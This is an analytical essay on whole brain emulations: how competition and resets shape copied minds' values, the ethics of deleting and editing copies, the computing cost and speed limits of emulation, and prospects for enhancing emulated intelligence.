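Selection can change what most emulations value even if no emulation changes its mind. Suppose there are equal numbers of two versions of Helen. One turns down any job that leaves no time for friends, and the other accepts such jobs. The second version gets more work, so it makes 1% more copies in each round of copying. After *n* rounds, it outnumbers the first by 1.01ⁿ to 1. After 500 rounds, which would take about 16 months at one round a day, the ratio is about 145 to 1. If the computers can run a million emulations, fewer than 7,000 will then still insist on seeing their friends.

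The ratio depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With 0.1% more copies per round, it would be only 1.6 to 1 after 500 rounds, and with 2% it would be about 20,000 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the difference survives copying and that the advantage stays constant. Employers might pay more for the sociable version once it became scarce, or a law might limit how many copies anyone could make.

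Hanson expects strong competition. In his account, companies scan a few exceptionally able people and copy them for each job until wages fall to roughly the cost of running the computer. Around a thousand "clans", each made up of copies of one person, dominate the economy. An emulation that works slightly less than its rivals may then be unable to pay for its hardware. Worldwide agreements could soften this competition, but Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that global coordination is very hard.

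In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld considers how such a world might affect moral values, relying mostly on Hanson's book. The table lists some of Oesterheld's predictions, including a few taken directly from Hanson.

| Feature of emulated life | Predicted effect on values | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| No need to farm animals or test drugs on them | more concern for animals | surroundings |
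| Suffering is easy to prevent | less concern about suffering | surroundings |
| Destroying nature would not endanger emulations | less concern for nature | surroundings |
| Low incomes | more self-sacrifice, religion and respect for authority; less tolerance and self-expression | surroundings |
| Employers want copies for particular jobs | willingness to make many copies, even for lives with little leisure | selection |
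| Many jobs are short | acceptance of a copy's death, and more concern for the clan than for its members | selection |
| Employers choose productive people | more cooperation, patience and respect for the law | selection |

Oesterheld says these arguments should shift anyone's estimates by single percentage points at most. This modesty is appropriate, especially for the predictions about surroundings. For example, the prediction about low incomes extrapolates from poor human societies to beings who never go hungry. Oesterheld also expects more regulation than Hanson does.

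The predictions about selection are more reliable because they follow from who gets copied. If they are right, a clan would keep the virtues that employers reward. Helen's punctuality and honesty with customers would probably last, but her refusal to falsify a safety report might not.

### Copies that go back to a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a clan could keep its values from drifting. It would save an emulation when it was rested and keen, and thoroughly test copies of it for loyalty, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software. For each job, the clan would start a fresh copy and delete it when the job was done, so no copy would run long enough for its values to change much. Shulman calls a group of copies that willingly accept this for shared aims a superorganism.

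He thinks competition would favour such groups. Their members would always work at their peak, trust each other, and test new training methods on thousands of copies, keeping only the best. A superorganism could also staff an entire police force with copies of one loyal officer. That force might protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship, since no officer would have second thoughts.

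Hanson disagrees in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so keeping them identical across many copies could be expensive. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A clan that kept restarting one version would fall behind in innovation. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits of cooperation at much lower cost. Each copy could agree before its creation on what it would own and when its life would end.

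Hanson's objection is convincing against the idea that one superorganism would take over the world, but it is less reassuring about values. He concedes that selection would somewhat favor emulations who peacefully accept such terms, and even a small advantage can matter after hundreds of rounds of copying.

Resets wouldn't stop selection either. They preserve the values in the saved state, but competition still determines whose saved state gets copied. Shulman himself warns that competition could force clans to adopt changes that raise output but put their sanity or values at some risk. A clan must also update its saved state sometimes, or its members will never learn anything new, and each update allows some drift. A clan that added one month of experience a year would take 1,200 years to accumulate a century of drift, but its members would learn very slowly.

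### The moral cost of resets

A company that ran one copy on each of 1,000 computers day and night, and replaced every copy after an hour, would delete almost nine million copies a year. Whether this is a moral catastrophe depends partly on what personal identity is. On a view like Parfit's, a copy that loses an hour has lost very little, because another copy continues nearly all of its psychology. Shulman compares the loss to waking up with no memory of the night before. But if each copy is a separate person, the company kills millions of people a year. Bradley and Saad consider the routine deletion of Emma's copies a serious wrong, and think the company would have to justify its treatment of her even if there were only a 1% chance that she has interests like a human's.

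The length of the copy's life matters too. A copy of Helen that ran for a year might make friends, forgive her sister and promise to visit Frank at Christmas. If the company then restored last year's version, Frank would still care about the promise, but the restored copy would not remember making it.

The copies Shulman describes consent to deletion, which removes part of the objection, but some might change their minds after they start work. If the company deletes them anyway, their objections disappear with them, and the next copy starts out as willing as the last. The company could then truthfully say that every worker agreed at the start. A fair system would at least have to let a copy refuse, record the refusal where later copies could read it, and let those copies reconsider. But that would allow the kind of change that resets are meant to prevent.

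Resets preserve bad values just as well as good ones. A clan whose founder despised foreigners could keep despising them for thousands of years, no matter how many its members met.

### Growth and corruption

Three emulations of a man with that prejudice might change in different ways. The first works alongside foreigners for ten years, realizes he was wrong about them and feels ashamed. A technician deletes the prejudice from the second overnight. In the third, faulty update rules slowly weaken all strong feelings, including his contempt. All three now treat foreigners decently, but only the first has clearly grown.

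The first man changed for a reason, and he could explain it to someone who still held his old view. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly say that philosophers should worry about moral judgements that change arbitrarily, but would probably welcome changes that come from reflection or discussion. The third man might check and find that his love for his children has faded too. The second is harder to judge, since he might have asked for the deletion after years of trying to overcome his prejudice, which would make the edit more like taking medicine.

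In such cases, it makes more sense to ask how the change came about, whether the emulation knew about it at the time, and whether it could still change its mind than to rely on the approval of the earlier or later self. Starting an old backup and asking whether it approves of what it became would still be a useful warning, because a sudden edit would probably horrify the earlier self. But the prejudiced man's backup would also disapprove of his tolerance, and Emma's case shows that the later self's approval is no more reliable on its own.

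Selection fits neither description. No individual Helen becomes worse when the Helens who see their friends become rare. The original Helen might still hate what her clan had become, and she could prevent some of this change by limiting in advance how many copies anyone may make of her.

### Consent to edited values

Bradley and Saad consider whether Emma's consent could justify editing her, and find four problems:

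1. The editing that makes her willing has to begin before she is willing, so she cannot have consented to it.
2. Consent must be informed, but the company's tests work only if it deceives her.
3. The treatment would normally harm her and is mainly for other people's benefit. It therefore requires stronger evidence of consent than routine medicine does, as giving a kidney to a stranger does.
4. Her mind changes so much along the way that agreeing at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

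They also doubt that a company could avoid the problem by creating a mind that from the start wants to be used. Such a mind should still have the chance to reflect on its values and change them, and if it changed them, its treatment could become wrong.

Helen is in a better position than Emma because she exists before the scan and could agree to particular edits in advance, without anyone deceiving her. She could choose edits that would benefit her, such as one that reduces her panic attacks. But if the emulation would be a new person, her agreement would be more like a parent's decision about a child and would justify much less.

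Her advance consent would also depend on predicting what she will want later, which people seem to do badly. Like Parfit's young Russian, Helen might try to bind her older self by asking the engineers to lock in her present values forever, because she can't imagine wanting different ones. A safer agreement would cover one small edit at a time and give the emulation a long trial period with its memories intact. The engineers would keep the unedited version, and someone with no stake in the result would ask the emulation whether it wanted to go back. Even then, the edit might have changed its answer, so the agreement should exclude any edit that makes the emulation less willing to question its own values.

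## How much faster could an emulated mind think, and what would copies add?

How quickly an emulation's values drift in calendar time depends on how fast it runs. The usual argument that it could run very fast compares brains with computer chips. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, while light travels at almost 300 million metres a second. A copy of a brain made of faster parts might therefore have the same thoughts much sooner.

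Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* says that an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times as fast could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. He meant these as illustrations, not forecasts. Hanson bases his typical speed of 1,000 times on an argument about costs. Because the brain does so much in parallel, he expects that doubling the hardware would double an emulation's speed over a wide range. An hour of thought would then cost about the same at any speed in that range, so employers would have little reason to use slow workers.

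Comparing neurons with transistors is misleading because a transistor does far less than a neuron. A chip needs hundreds of calculations to update one detailed model neuron, and many more for the thousands of synapses attached to it. The brain's neurons also all work at once, while a chip simulating millions of neurons has to update them in batches. An emulation's speed therefore depends on how much calculation it takes to emulate the whole brain and how quickly the chips can exchange results.

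### The computing bill

Nobody knows how much computation a faithful emulation would take. The 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication) per second. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this range by considering two reference scenarios.

In the simpler scenario, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs. Simulating such a neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, not counting the synapses. In the more detailed scenario, each neuron has five electrically linked segments, and its synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither model could form lasting memories, and both leave out neuromodulators. In their web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations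 a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

djbinder's LessWrong memo converts these needs into chips and dollars. The AI model Claude helped to produce its rough figures, so they are worth checking. For the more detailed scenario, the memo takes the cost of each part from the 2025 review's data:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations a second = 3.0 × 10¹⁷
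- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 operations a second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The arithmetic is right, and the total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ fits the web edition's round figure. Synapses account for 98% of it.

The memo's standard chip is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind brain models use, so the calculation alone would take about 209,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would take more chips, perhaps a million. But most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives would need 10 to 50 times fewer operations overall.

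Memory then becomes the limit. The memo includes long-term learning, which the review's scenarios leave out, and this doubles the memory needed for each synapse. After some savings from less precise arithmetic, the emulation needs about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, and its most optimistic is 10,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

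Other sources give similar numbers. Schons writes in an Asimov Press essay that a human simulation would take 20,000 graphics processors, even with the simplest neurons. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) describes a run of 10 billion neurons on 2,000 processors and estimates that a whole brain would need tens of thousands. These figures support each other less than they seem to, because the memo and the essay both draw on the 2025 review and the 2022 estimate concerns a different model.

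The memo's weakest step is cutting the number of chips from 40,000 to 20,000 or fewer by deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps 50% to 90% of them. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. It would be risky in an emulation of a particular person, since some of what makes that person unusual may depend on weak connections. If the aim is to preserve someone's values, the memo's upper figure of about $80,000 an hour is safer to use.

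### Why ten times real time is hard

A simulation must finish each time step before starting the next. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, an emulation running at *N* times real time has 100/*N* microseconds to compute it.

The memo concludes that emulations might run at up to about five times human speed. On its 20,000-chip machine, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons. A detailed neuron takes 345 operations per step, so each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do at most 130 trillion operations a second with low-precision arithmetic, so this takes about 11 microseconds. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for updating synapses and exchanging signals. At ten times real time, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

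This rules out ten times real time on that machine. With 40,000 chips, each would hold half as many neurons and finish simulating them in about 6 microseconds, leaving 4 for everything else. But more chips don't make messages travel faster. A round trip across a computer network takes about a microsecond, the full length of a step at 100 times real time. According to the memo, probably no number of chips of this kind could go beyond that speed.

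Its assumption that every chip has to wait for all the others at every step is too strict. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so engineers could keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip and send long-distance signals less often. For a connection with a delay of 5 milliseconds, an emulation running 100 times as fast as a brain would have 50 microseconds to deliver the signal. The assumption that the chips always work at their maximum rate is too generous, because real programs seldom achieve it. At half that rate, the 20,000-chip machine could run at little more than four times real time.

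Actual human-scale simulations are much slower. The Fudan University simulation in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) needed 65 seconds of computing for each second of brain time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second, because neurons that fire more often send more messages. The model used the simplest kind of neuron, had 48 trillion synapses, and could not learn. It also advanced in steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as the memo's.

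Reaching five times real time would require a 325-fold improvement on even the best of these results, while running a much more demanding model. The hardware was modest by current standards, with 16 gigabytes of memory per processor. But Schons attributes the slowness mainly to communication, because the processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on the same kind of model, also identifies memory and communication as the bottleneck. It reports that no technology at the time could run a nearly whole human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

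### Simpler models and faster chips

An emulation would need fewer chips if much of the brain's biological detail turned out not to matter. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's abilities. His central estimate was 10¹⁵ operations a second, about a fourteen-thousandth of what the detailed scenario requires. About 15 H100s could do that. But a machine could match a woman's skill at chess or diagnosis without reproducing any of her conscience, so his figure may be far too low for an emulation of her.

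Distillation, or training a small neural network to imitate a larger model, is another way to reduce the computing needed. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the electrical pulses and voltage of 24 detailed neuron models from the signals each one received. They used the networks' errors to measure how complex each neuron was, and concluded that the shape of human neurons' branches and the way their synapses respond make them more complex. Human neurons may therefore be especially hard to replace with a model that needs little computing.

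Engineers could also distil an entire emulation by training a network on its behaviour. The memo's guess is that this would work fairly well for the next few seconds of a person's responses. Capturing how the person's beliefs and habits change might require running the full emulation for years to produce enough training data. The trained network would be a simulation of the emulation and would have the same weakness as a chatbot trained on a diary.

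Specialised chips have greatly sped up simulations of small networks of neurons. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to speed up a standard model of the cortical tissue beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. A machine built from brain-like chips reached real time in 2019, and in 2023 a system of 35 linked boards with reconfigurable chips ran the model 20 times faster than real time.

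A human brain has 860,000 times as many neurons as this patch, and communication gets harder as a network grows. The race is also limited evidence about emulating particular people, because a program can match the benchmark's reference activity even if it gives all the synapses in a group the same strength, or generates connections from random numbers as it runs instead of storing them. These shortcuts save a lot of memory, but an emulation of a particular person can't use them.

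Some analogue chips are much faster. The circuits in BrainScaleS, a system built at Heidelberg University, behave physically like neurons and run about 1,000 times as fast as biological ones. This shows that Hanson's speed is possible for an artificial neuron, but the current chip has only 512 of them. Hala Point, a larger brain-like machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such machines to match a human brain's neurons and more than 1,300 to match its synapses.

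Ordinary hardware will improve as well, but unevenly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold over the same period. Going from 5 to 1,000 times real time, a 200-fold increase, would take about ten years at the first rate and about 31 at the second. Communication is already the bottleneck, so 31 years is the more realistic estimate. Even that may be optimistic, because the delay on a link usually improves more slowly than its capacity.

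### Light and heat

No signal can travel faster than light, so a faster emulation must fit in a smaller space. The table shows how far light travels during one 0.1-millisecond step of brain time. The last column shows how long a ten-minute phone call would seem to an emulation that stayed at full speed.

| Speed compared with a brain | Time available for one step | Distance light travels | How long a ten-minute call seems |
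|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 6 km | 50 minutes |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 17 hours |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | 19 years |

At a million times real time, two chips that had to exchange signals at every step could be no more than 3 centimetres apart, or 1.5 if each had to wait for a reply. A data centre with 20,000 chips is far too large. The brain's own delays loosen this limit, since regions whose signals normally take 5 milliseconds to arrive could be up to 1.5 metres apart, but the whole machine would still have to fit in a small room.

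It would also get extremely hot. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per thought would need 20 megawatts, the output of a small power station, to run a million times as fast. Today's chips are much less efficient. The memo's 20,000 H100s would draw up to 14 megawatts to run at five times real time. Running at a million times real time with the same energy per step would take 2.8 terawatts, not far below the world's average electricity output. Bostrom's fastest emulation would therefore need a different kind of hardware.

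Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed is less extreme. Today's networks could not support it, but the speed of light would still allow a machine 30 metres across. No physical law seems to rule it out, though nobody has shown how to build a human-scale machine that fast. Five times real time is a plausible early target, and an early emulation could easily be slower than a person.

### What speed and copies can do

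Thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of a job. Suppose a researcher spends half of a two-year project thinking and the other half waiting for seedlings to grow. If she thought five times as fast, the project would take 1.2 years. If she thought 1,000 times as fast, it would still take just over a year, because the seedlings wouldn't grow any faster. She would also experience that year of waiting as a thousand years unless she slowed down or paused.

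The same reasoning applies to copies. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that workers can't share limits how much extra workers help. If *p* is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves and *n* is the number of workers, the job finishes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose an emulation would need 10,000 hours to compile a dictionary. Only one mind can plan the book and make the entries consistent, which takes 1,000 of those hours. A hundred copies could share the other 9,000 hours of work and finish it in 90. The dictionary would then take 1,090 hours, about 9.2 times faster than with one emulation. A thousand copies would reduce the time only to 1,009 hours.

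| Share of the work that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Speed and copying work well together because speed also shortens the part of the work that copies can't share. If the hundred lexicographers ran at five times real time, they would finish in 218 hours, about 46 times faster than one emulation at normal speed. Real teams would do worse than Amdahl's formula predicts because the formula omits the time workers spend coordinating. A hundred copies form 4,950 possible pairs, and each copy may need to know what some of the others have decided. Copies of one person would understand each other's abbreviations, which might save some coordination time.

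Copying would not make the dictionary cheaper, since the copies would still need 10,000 hours in total to write it. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run at five times real time, each hour of its thought costs $8,000, so the dictionary would cost $80 million. A person paid $200 an hour, the memo's figure for a senior professional, could write it for $2 million. Running many copies would also take a large share of the world's chips. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 of them, the entire supply could run 2,000 emulations.

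If emulations become cheap, the greatest advantage of copying may be in training. It takes well over a decade to train a surgeon, and a hospital that needs 50 surgeons has to find 50 people willing to do it. An emulated surgeon would need to train only once, and every later copy would start with the full skill. Copies could also try different approaches to a problem at the same time, but they would need different instructions or some randomness to keep them from all doing the same thing.

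### When more thinking isn't enough

Whether more attempts help depends on why the first one failed. Suppose an emulation has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle each time it tries, and attempts are independent. Then there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 copies succeeds. But if the emulation lacks an idea that the solution requires, its chance may be close to zero on every attempt, and the 20 copies would probably all fail.

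Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 strangers estimate the cost of a bridge and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. Copies of a single engineer share her training and her habit of underestimating labour costs. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error by only about 29%, and averaging a thousand would do hardly any better. Adding a second engineer with different habits could improve the estimate more than adding all those copies.

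The work some problems require also grows faster than any likely increase in speed. If a planner has to compare every combination of a list of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would therefore let her handle only about ten more choices in the same time, and thinking a million times as fast would add about 20. A thousand copies of her would also add about ten. To do much better, she would need a method that avoids checking every combination.

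Time can help people find such methods. Someone with ten years to work can read, take notes, learn new mathematics and use a computer, so she may solve problems that seemed beyond her in an afternoon. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof, and he needed another year to repair it. A faster emulation could finish such a project in much less calendar time. But Wiles also relied on ideas that other mathematicians had developed, and an emulation thinking 1,000 times faster than everyone else would experience a long wait for other people to develop new ones.

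Extra time could improve moral decisions too. If a nurse has an hour to decide whether to report a colleague's mistake, an emulation of her running at five times normal speed would have the equivalent of five hours. It could calm down, consider how each person would be affected, and notice that it was partly motivated by an old grudge. It could also use the time to think up a better excuse for staying silent. A committee of its copies would be a poor safeguard, since an excuse that persuaded one would probably persuade the rest.

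## Could an emulated mind become far more intelligent, and would the growth be exponential?

Running an emulation faster, or copying it, doesn't change how it thinks. A perfect emulation of a plumber of average intelligence would also have average intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes this point by distinguishing methods of making minds that engineers can easily extend from methods they can't. Engineers who produce a mind by training a program can probably train a better one later in much the same way, but making brain emulations more accurate only brings them closer to the brains that people already have.

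Making an emulation more intelligent would therefore require modifying it. Engineers could read and alter every simulated synapse, which no surgeon can do in a living brain, but they would find it difficult to know which changes to make.

### Ways to change an emulated brain

One proposal is to add neurons. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra computing power could provide something like a larger working memory, the small store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but lose track of 4,738 times 629 because there are too many intermediate results to hold. With a much larger store, a lawyer might compare every clause of a contract at once.

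More powerful chips alone wouldn't enlarge working memory, because they would only run the same brain faster. Engineers would have to add simulated neurons, decide which existing neurons each one should connect to, and let the enlarged brain learn to use them. A child's brain takes about two decades to wire itself through growth and experience, and nobody understands the rules well enough to repeat this in an adult. It is also unknown whether working memory is small because it has too few neurons or because the items in it interfere with one another, in which case extra neurons might not help much.

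Engineers could also edit how an emulation learns and what motivates it. Sotala notes that an emulation might imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. An edit could be more precise than a pill, which reaches the whole body. It could, for example, strengthen one kind of synapse in one region. An emulated adult might regain a small child's ease with languages, or work for months without boredom. Such edits would depend on the slower update rules. Tsvi notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey posted on LessWrong, that researchers still barely understand these rules.

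Editing motivation is risky even for someone who understands it. Removing boredom, for example, might leave a mathematician stuck on a hopeless approach. Sotala also warns of "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. A woman grieving for her friends might make herself believe they are still alive, and she would then see no reason to reverse the edit.

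A third proposal is to connect the emulation directly to other software. For example, when the emulation wanted to multiply two numbers, an ordinary processor could do the calculation. A program would have to recognise the intention from the activity of the neurons, work out which numbers they represented, and return the answer in a form the neurons could use. This decoding would be difficult, and it would save only a few seconds per calculation compared with using a calculator.

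Sotala discusses a bolder version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex" for understanding computer code. People see a blue cup as blue in both sunlight and lamplight because the visual system corrects for the lighting. A programmer with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two differently written programs do the same job. To build one, engineers would need to know how the visual cortex does this for colour, invent an equivalent for code, and connect it so that the rest of the brain could use its results.

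The most radical proposal is to join minds. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose linking separate brains in a similar way, with at least millions of connections, until each person could draw on what the other knows. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. The implants Sotala and Valpola describe had at most about a hundred electrodes, but two emulations would need none, because software could pass signals between them.

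Knowing what to connect is harder. The halves of one brain learn to interpret each other's signals as they grow up together, but the physicist's brain might not be able to interpret the pattern of activity that represents inflation in the economist's. Sotala and Valpola hope that joined brains would learn to understand each other because the cortex seems to process all kinds of information in much the same way. For instance, when researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, it developed visual responses. This is good evidence that a brain can learn to use a new sense, but another adult's memories are far more complicated than a sense. Sotala and Valpola also assume that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex processes information, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Zanichelli and colleagues found.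 Copies of one person would be the easiest minds to join, since their brains would represent things in nearly the same way, but they would have the least to teach each other.

Trial and error could replace some of this missing knowledge. Sotala suggests that an emulation could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, change each one differently, and keep the changes that helped. Copies suit these experiments well because they can start from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier tests. But djbinder's estimates imply that an hour of emulated thought would cost $8,000, so following one altered copy through a year of its life would cost about $70 million, and following a thousand would cost $70 billion. Shorter tests would be cheaper but could miss slow damage, such as memories that became unstable after two years. A failed change might also mean that the engineers had injured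 a person.

### What larger brains and drugs do for people

No one has made an adult more intelligent by enlarging the brain, so the nearest evidence comes from natural differences between people. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, based on reviews from 2005 and 2009. A 2015 analysis of 88 studies by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.24. On these figures, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 4 to 6 IQ points higher, and brain size would account for about 6% to 16% of the variation in scores.

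Nobody in these studies had a brain twice the average size, so there is no evidence that the relationship between brain size and IQ stays linear that far. If a standard deviation is roughly a tenth of average brain size, doubling the brain is an increase of ten standard deviations. A linear relationship would then predict a gain of 36 to 60 IQ points. Brain size may not cause all of the difference in scores, since good nutrition in childhood could improve both brain size and scores. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, yet men don't score higher on intelligence tests overall. Also, people with large brains grew them as a whole, which is very different from inserting extra neurons into a finished brain.

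Drugs are closer to what engineers would do, because they alter a brain that already works. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled experiments on healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved it by 0.12. The larger effect would move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The experiments showed no clear benefit from a third stimulant, dextroamphetamine.

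These small gains may have drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues say that stimulants such as methylphenidate help people focus for long periods but reduce relaxed, wandering thought and attention to their surroundings. That could suit an accountant checking a spreadsheet better than a novelist looking for a plot. A larger dose doesn't bring a proportionally larger benefit, and too much makes people agitated.

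The drug results suggest that no simple chemical change would make a healthy brain much more intelligent. They don't set a limit for emulations, because engineers could make changes that no drug can produce.

### If a change is good, why has it not evolved?

The modest effect of drugs is less surprising given an argument that Bostrom and colleagues develop from an earlier chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Evolution has had a very long time to improve the brain, so anyone who proposes a simple improvement should be able to explain why people don't have it already. If there is no good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

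Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of explanation. The first is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborn babies. Hunter-gatherers couldn't choose to find more food when it was scarce, so a larger brain could have been fatal. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. Neither limit applies to an emulation, since simulated neurons run on electricity and take up no room in a skull. Doubling the neurons would still roughly double the number of chips and the power they draw, but a company can choose to pay for that.

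The second explanation is that evolution could not have produced the change, or has not had time to. Living cells can't make silicon chips, for example. Evolution can also get stuck, because it usually moves in small steps and harmful steps tend to die out. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix. People might be better off without one, but an appendix becomes more prone to infection as it gets smaller. An engineer can make several changes at once and skip the harmful stages. Evolution is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a recessive mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% would need about 9,200 generations, or well over 200,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population.

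The third is that evolution favours traits that help organisms leave more descendants, but people also want other things. A great talent for abstract mathematics, for example, probably did little to help people survive on the savannah.

The table applies these tests to five possible changes to an emulation.

| Change | Why people may not have it already | Does the reason still apply to an emulation? |
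|---|---|---|
| More neurons | birth canal and food supply | no, if someone pays for the hardware |
| A direct link to calculating software | cells cannot build computer chips | no |
| More talent for abstract mathematics | little use to hunter-gatherers; might take brain tissue from smell or navigation | probably not |
| Better memory for every detail | energy costs, or because forgetting is useful | yes, if forgetting is useful |
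| No sleep | sleep saves energy but also has functions that scientists poorly understand | nobody can tell |

A change that passes these tests might still fail. In 2009 Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, argued that natural selection has shaped each part of the brain to work with the others as they are, so improving one part could make the others work worse. The human frontal cortex is much larger than a chimpanzee's, but enlarging it again wouldn't necessarily produce a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that some features of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people unusually sociable and trusting, come from a frontal cortex that is too large for the rest of the brain.

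Yudkowsky's objection is a serious problem for adding neurons, because removing the limit on skull size would not keep the parts of a larger brain in balance. But brains are quite adaptable. Sotala and Valpola describe mice that scientists bred with a gene for an additional light-sensitive pigment. The mice could then distinguish more colours, although nobody had redesigned their brains to use the new signals. Engineers might enlarge every region in proportion, a little at a time, and let the emulation adapt to each step.

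This adaptability could also counteract enhancements. If engineers strengthened all of an emulation's synapses by 10%, its neurons might become less responsive until their activity returned to normal. Small gains, tested one at a time, therefore seem much more likely than a sudden leap.

### What "exponential" means

Whether small gains could add up to something enormous depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier. People often say that intelligence would then grow exponentially, usually meaning very fast. In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same proportion in every equal period, so it always takes the same time to double. A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially, but it takes 35 years to double.

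A simple equation separates exponential growth from slower and faster kinds:

*dI/dt* = *kI*ᵖ

Here *I* is a mind's ability, *t* is time, and *dI/dt* is the rate at which ability grows. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly current ability affects further growth. If *p* is 0, ability grows at a constant rate, however capable the mind already is. If *p* is 1, doubling a mind's ability doubles its rate of improvement, so growth is exponential. If *p* is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

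The table shows what happens when *k* is 1 and ability starts at 1, with time in years.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at time *t* | (1 + *t*/2)² | eᵗ | 1/(1 − *t*/2)² |
| After 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| After 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| After 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Time to double from 1 to 2 | 0.83 years | 0.69 years | 0.59 years |
| Time to double from 2 to 4 | 1.17 years | 0.69 years | 0.41 years |

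When *p* is 1.5, ability becomes infinite after two years. That is physically impossible, so the equation would have to stop applying before then. The values in the three columns are still fairly close after one year, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which kind of growth was under way.

The equation needs a scale on which "twice the ability" is meaningful. IQ only shows how someone compares with other people, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the ability of an IQ of 70. The choice of scale can also change whether growth is exponential. If an emulation's score doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, its growth is exponential. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds one point, the same progress goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, which is linear.

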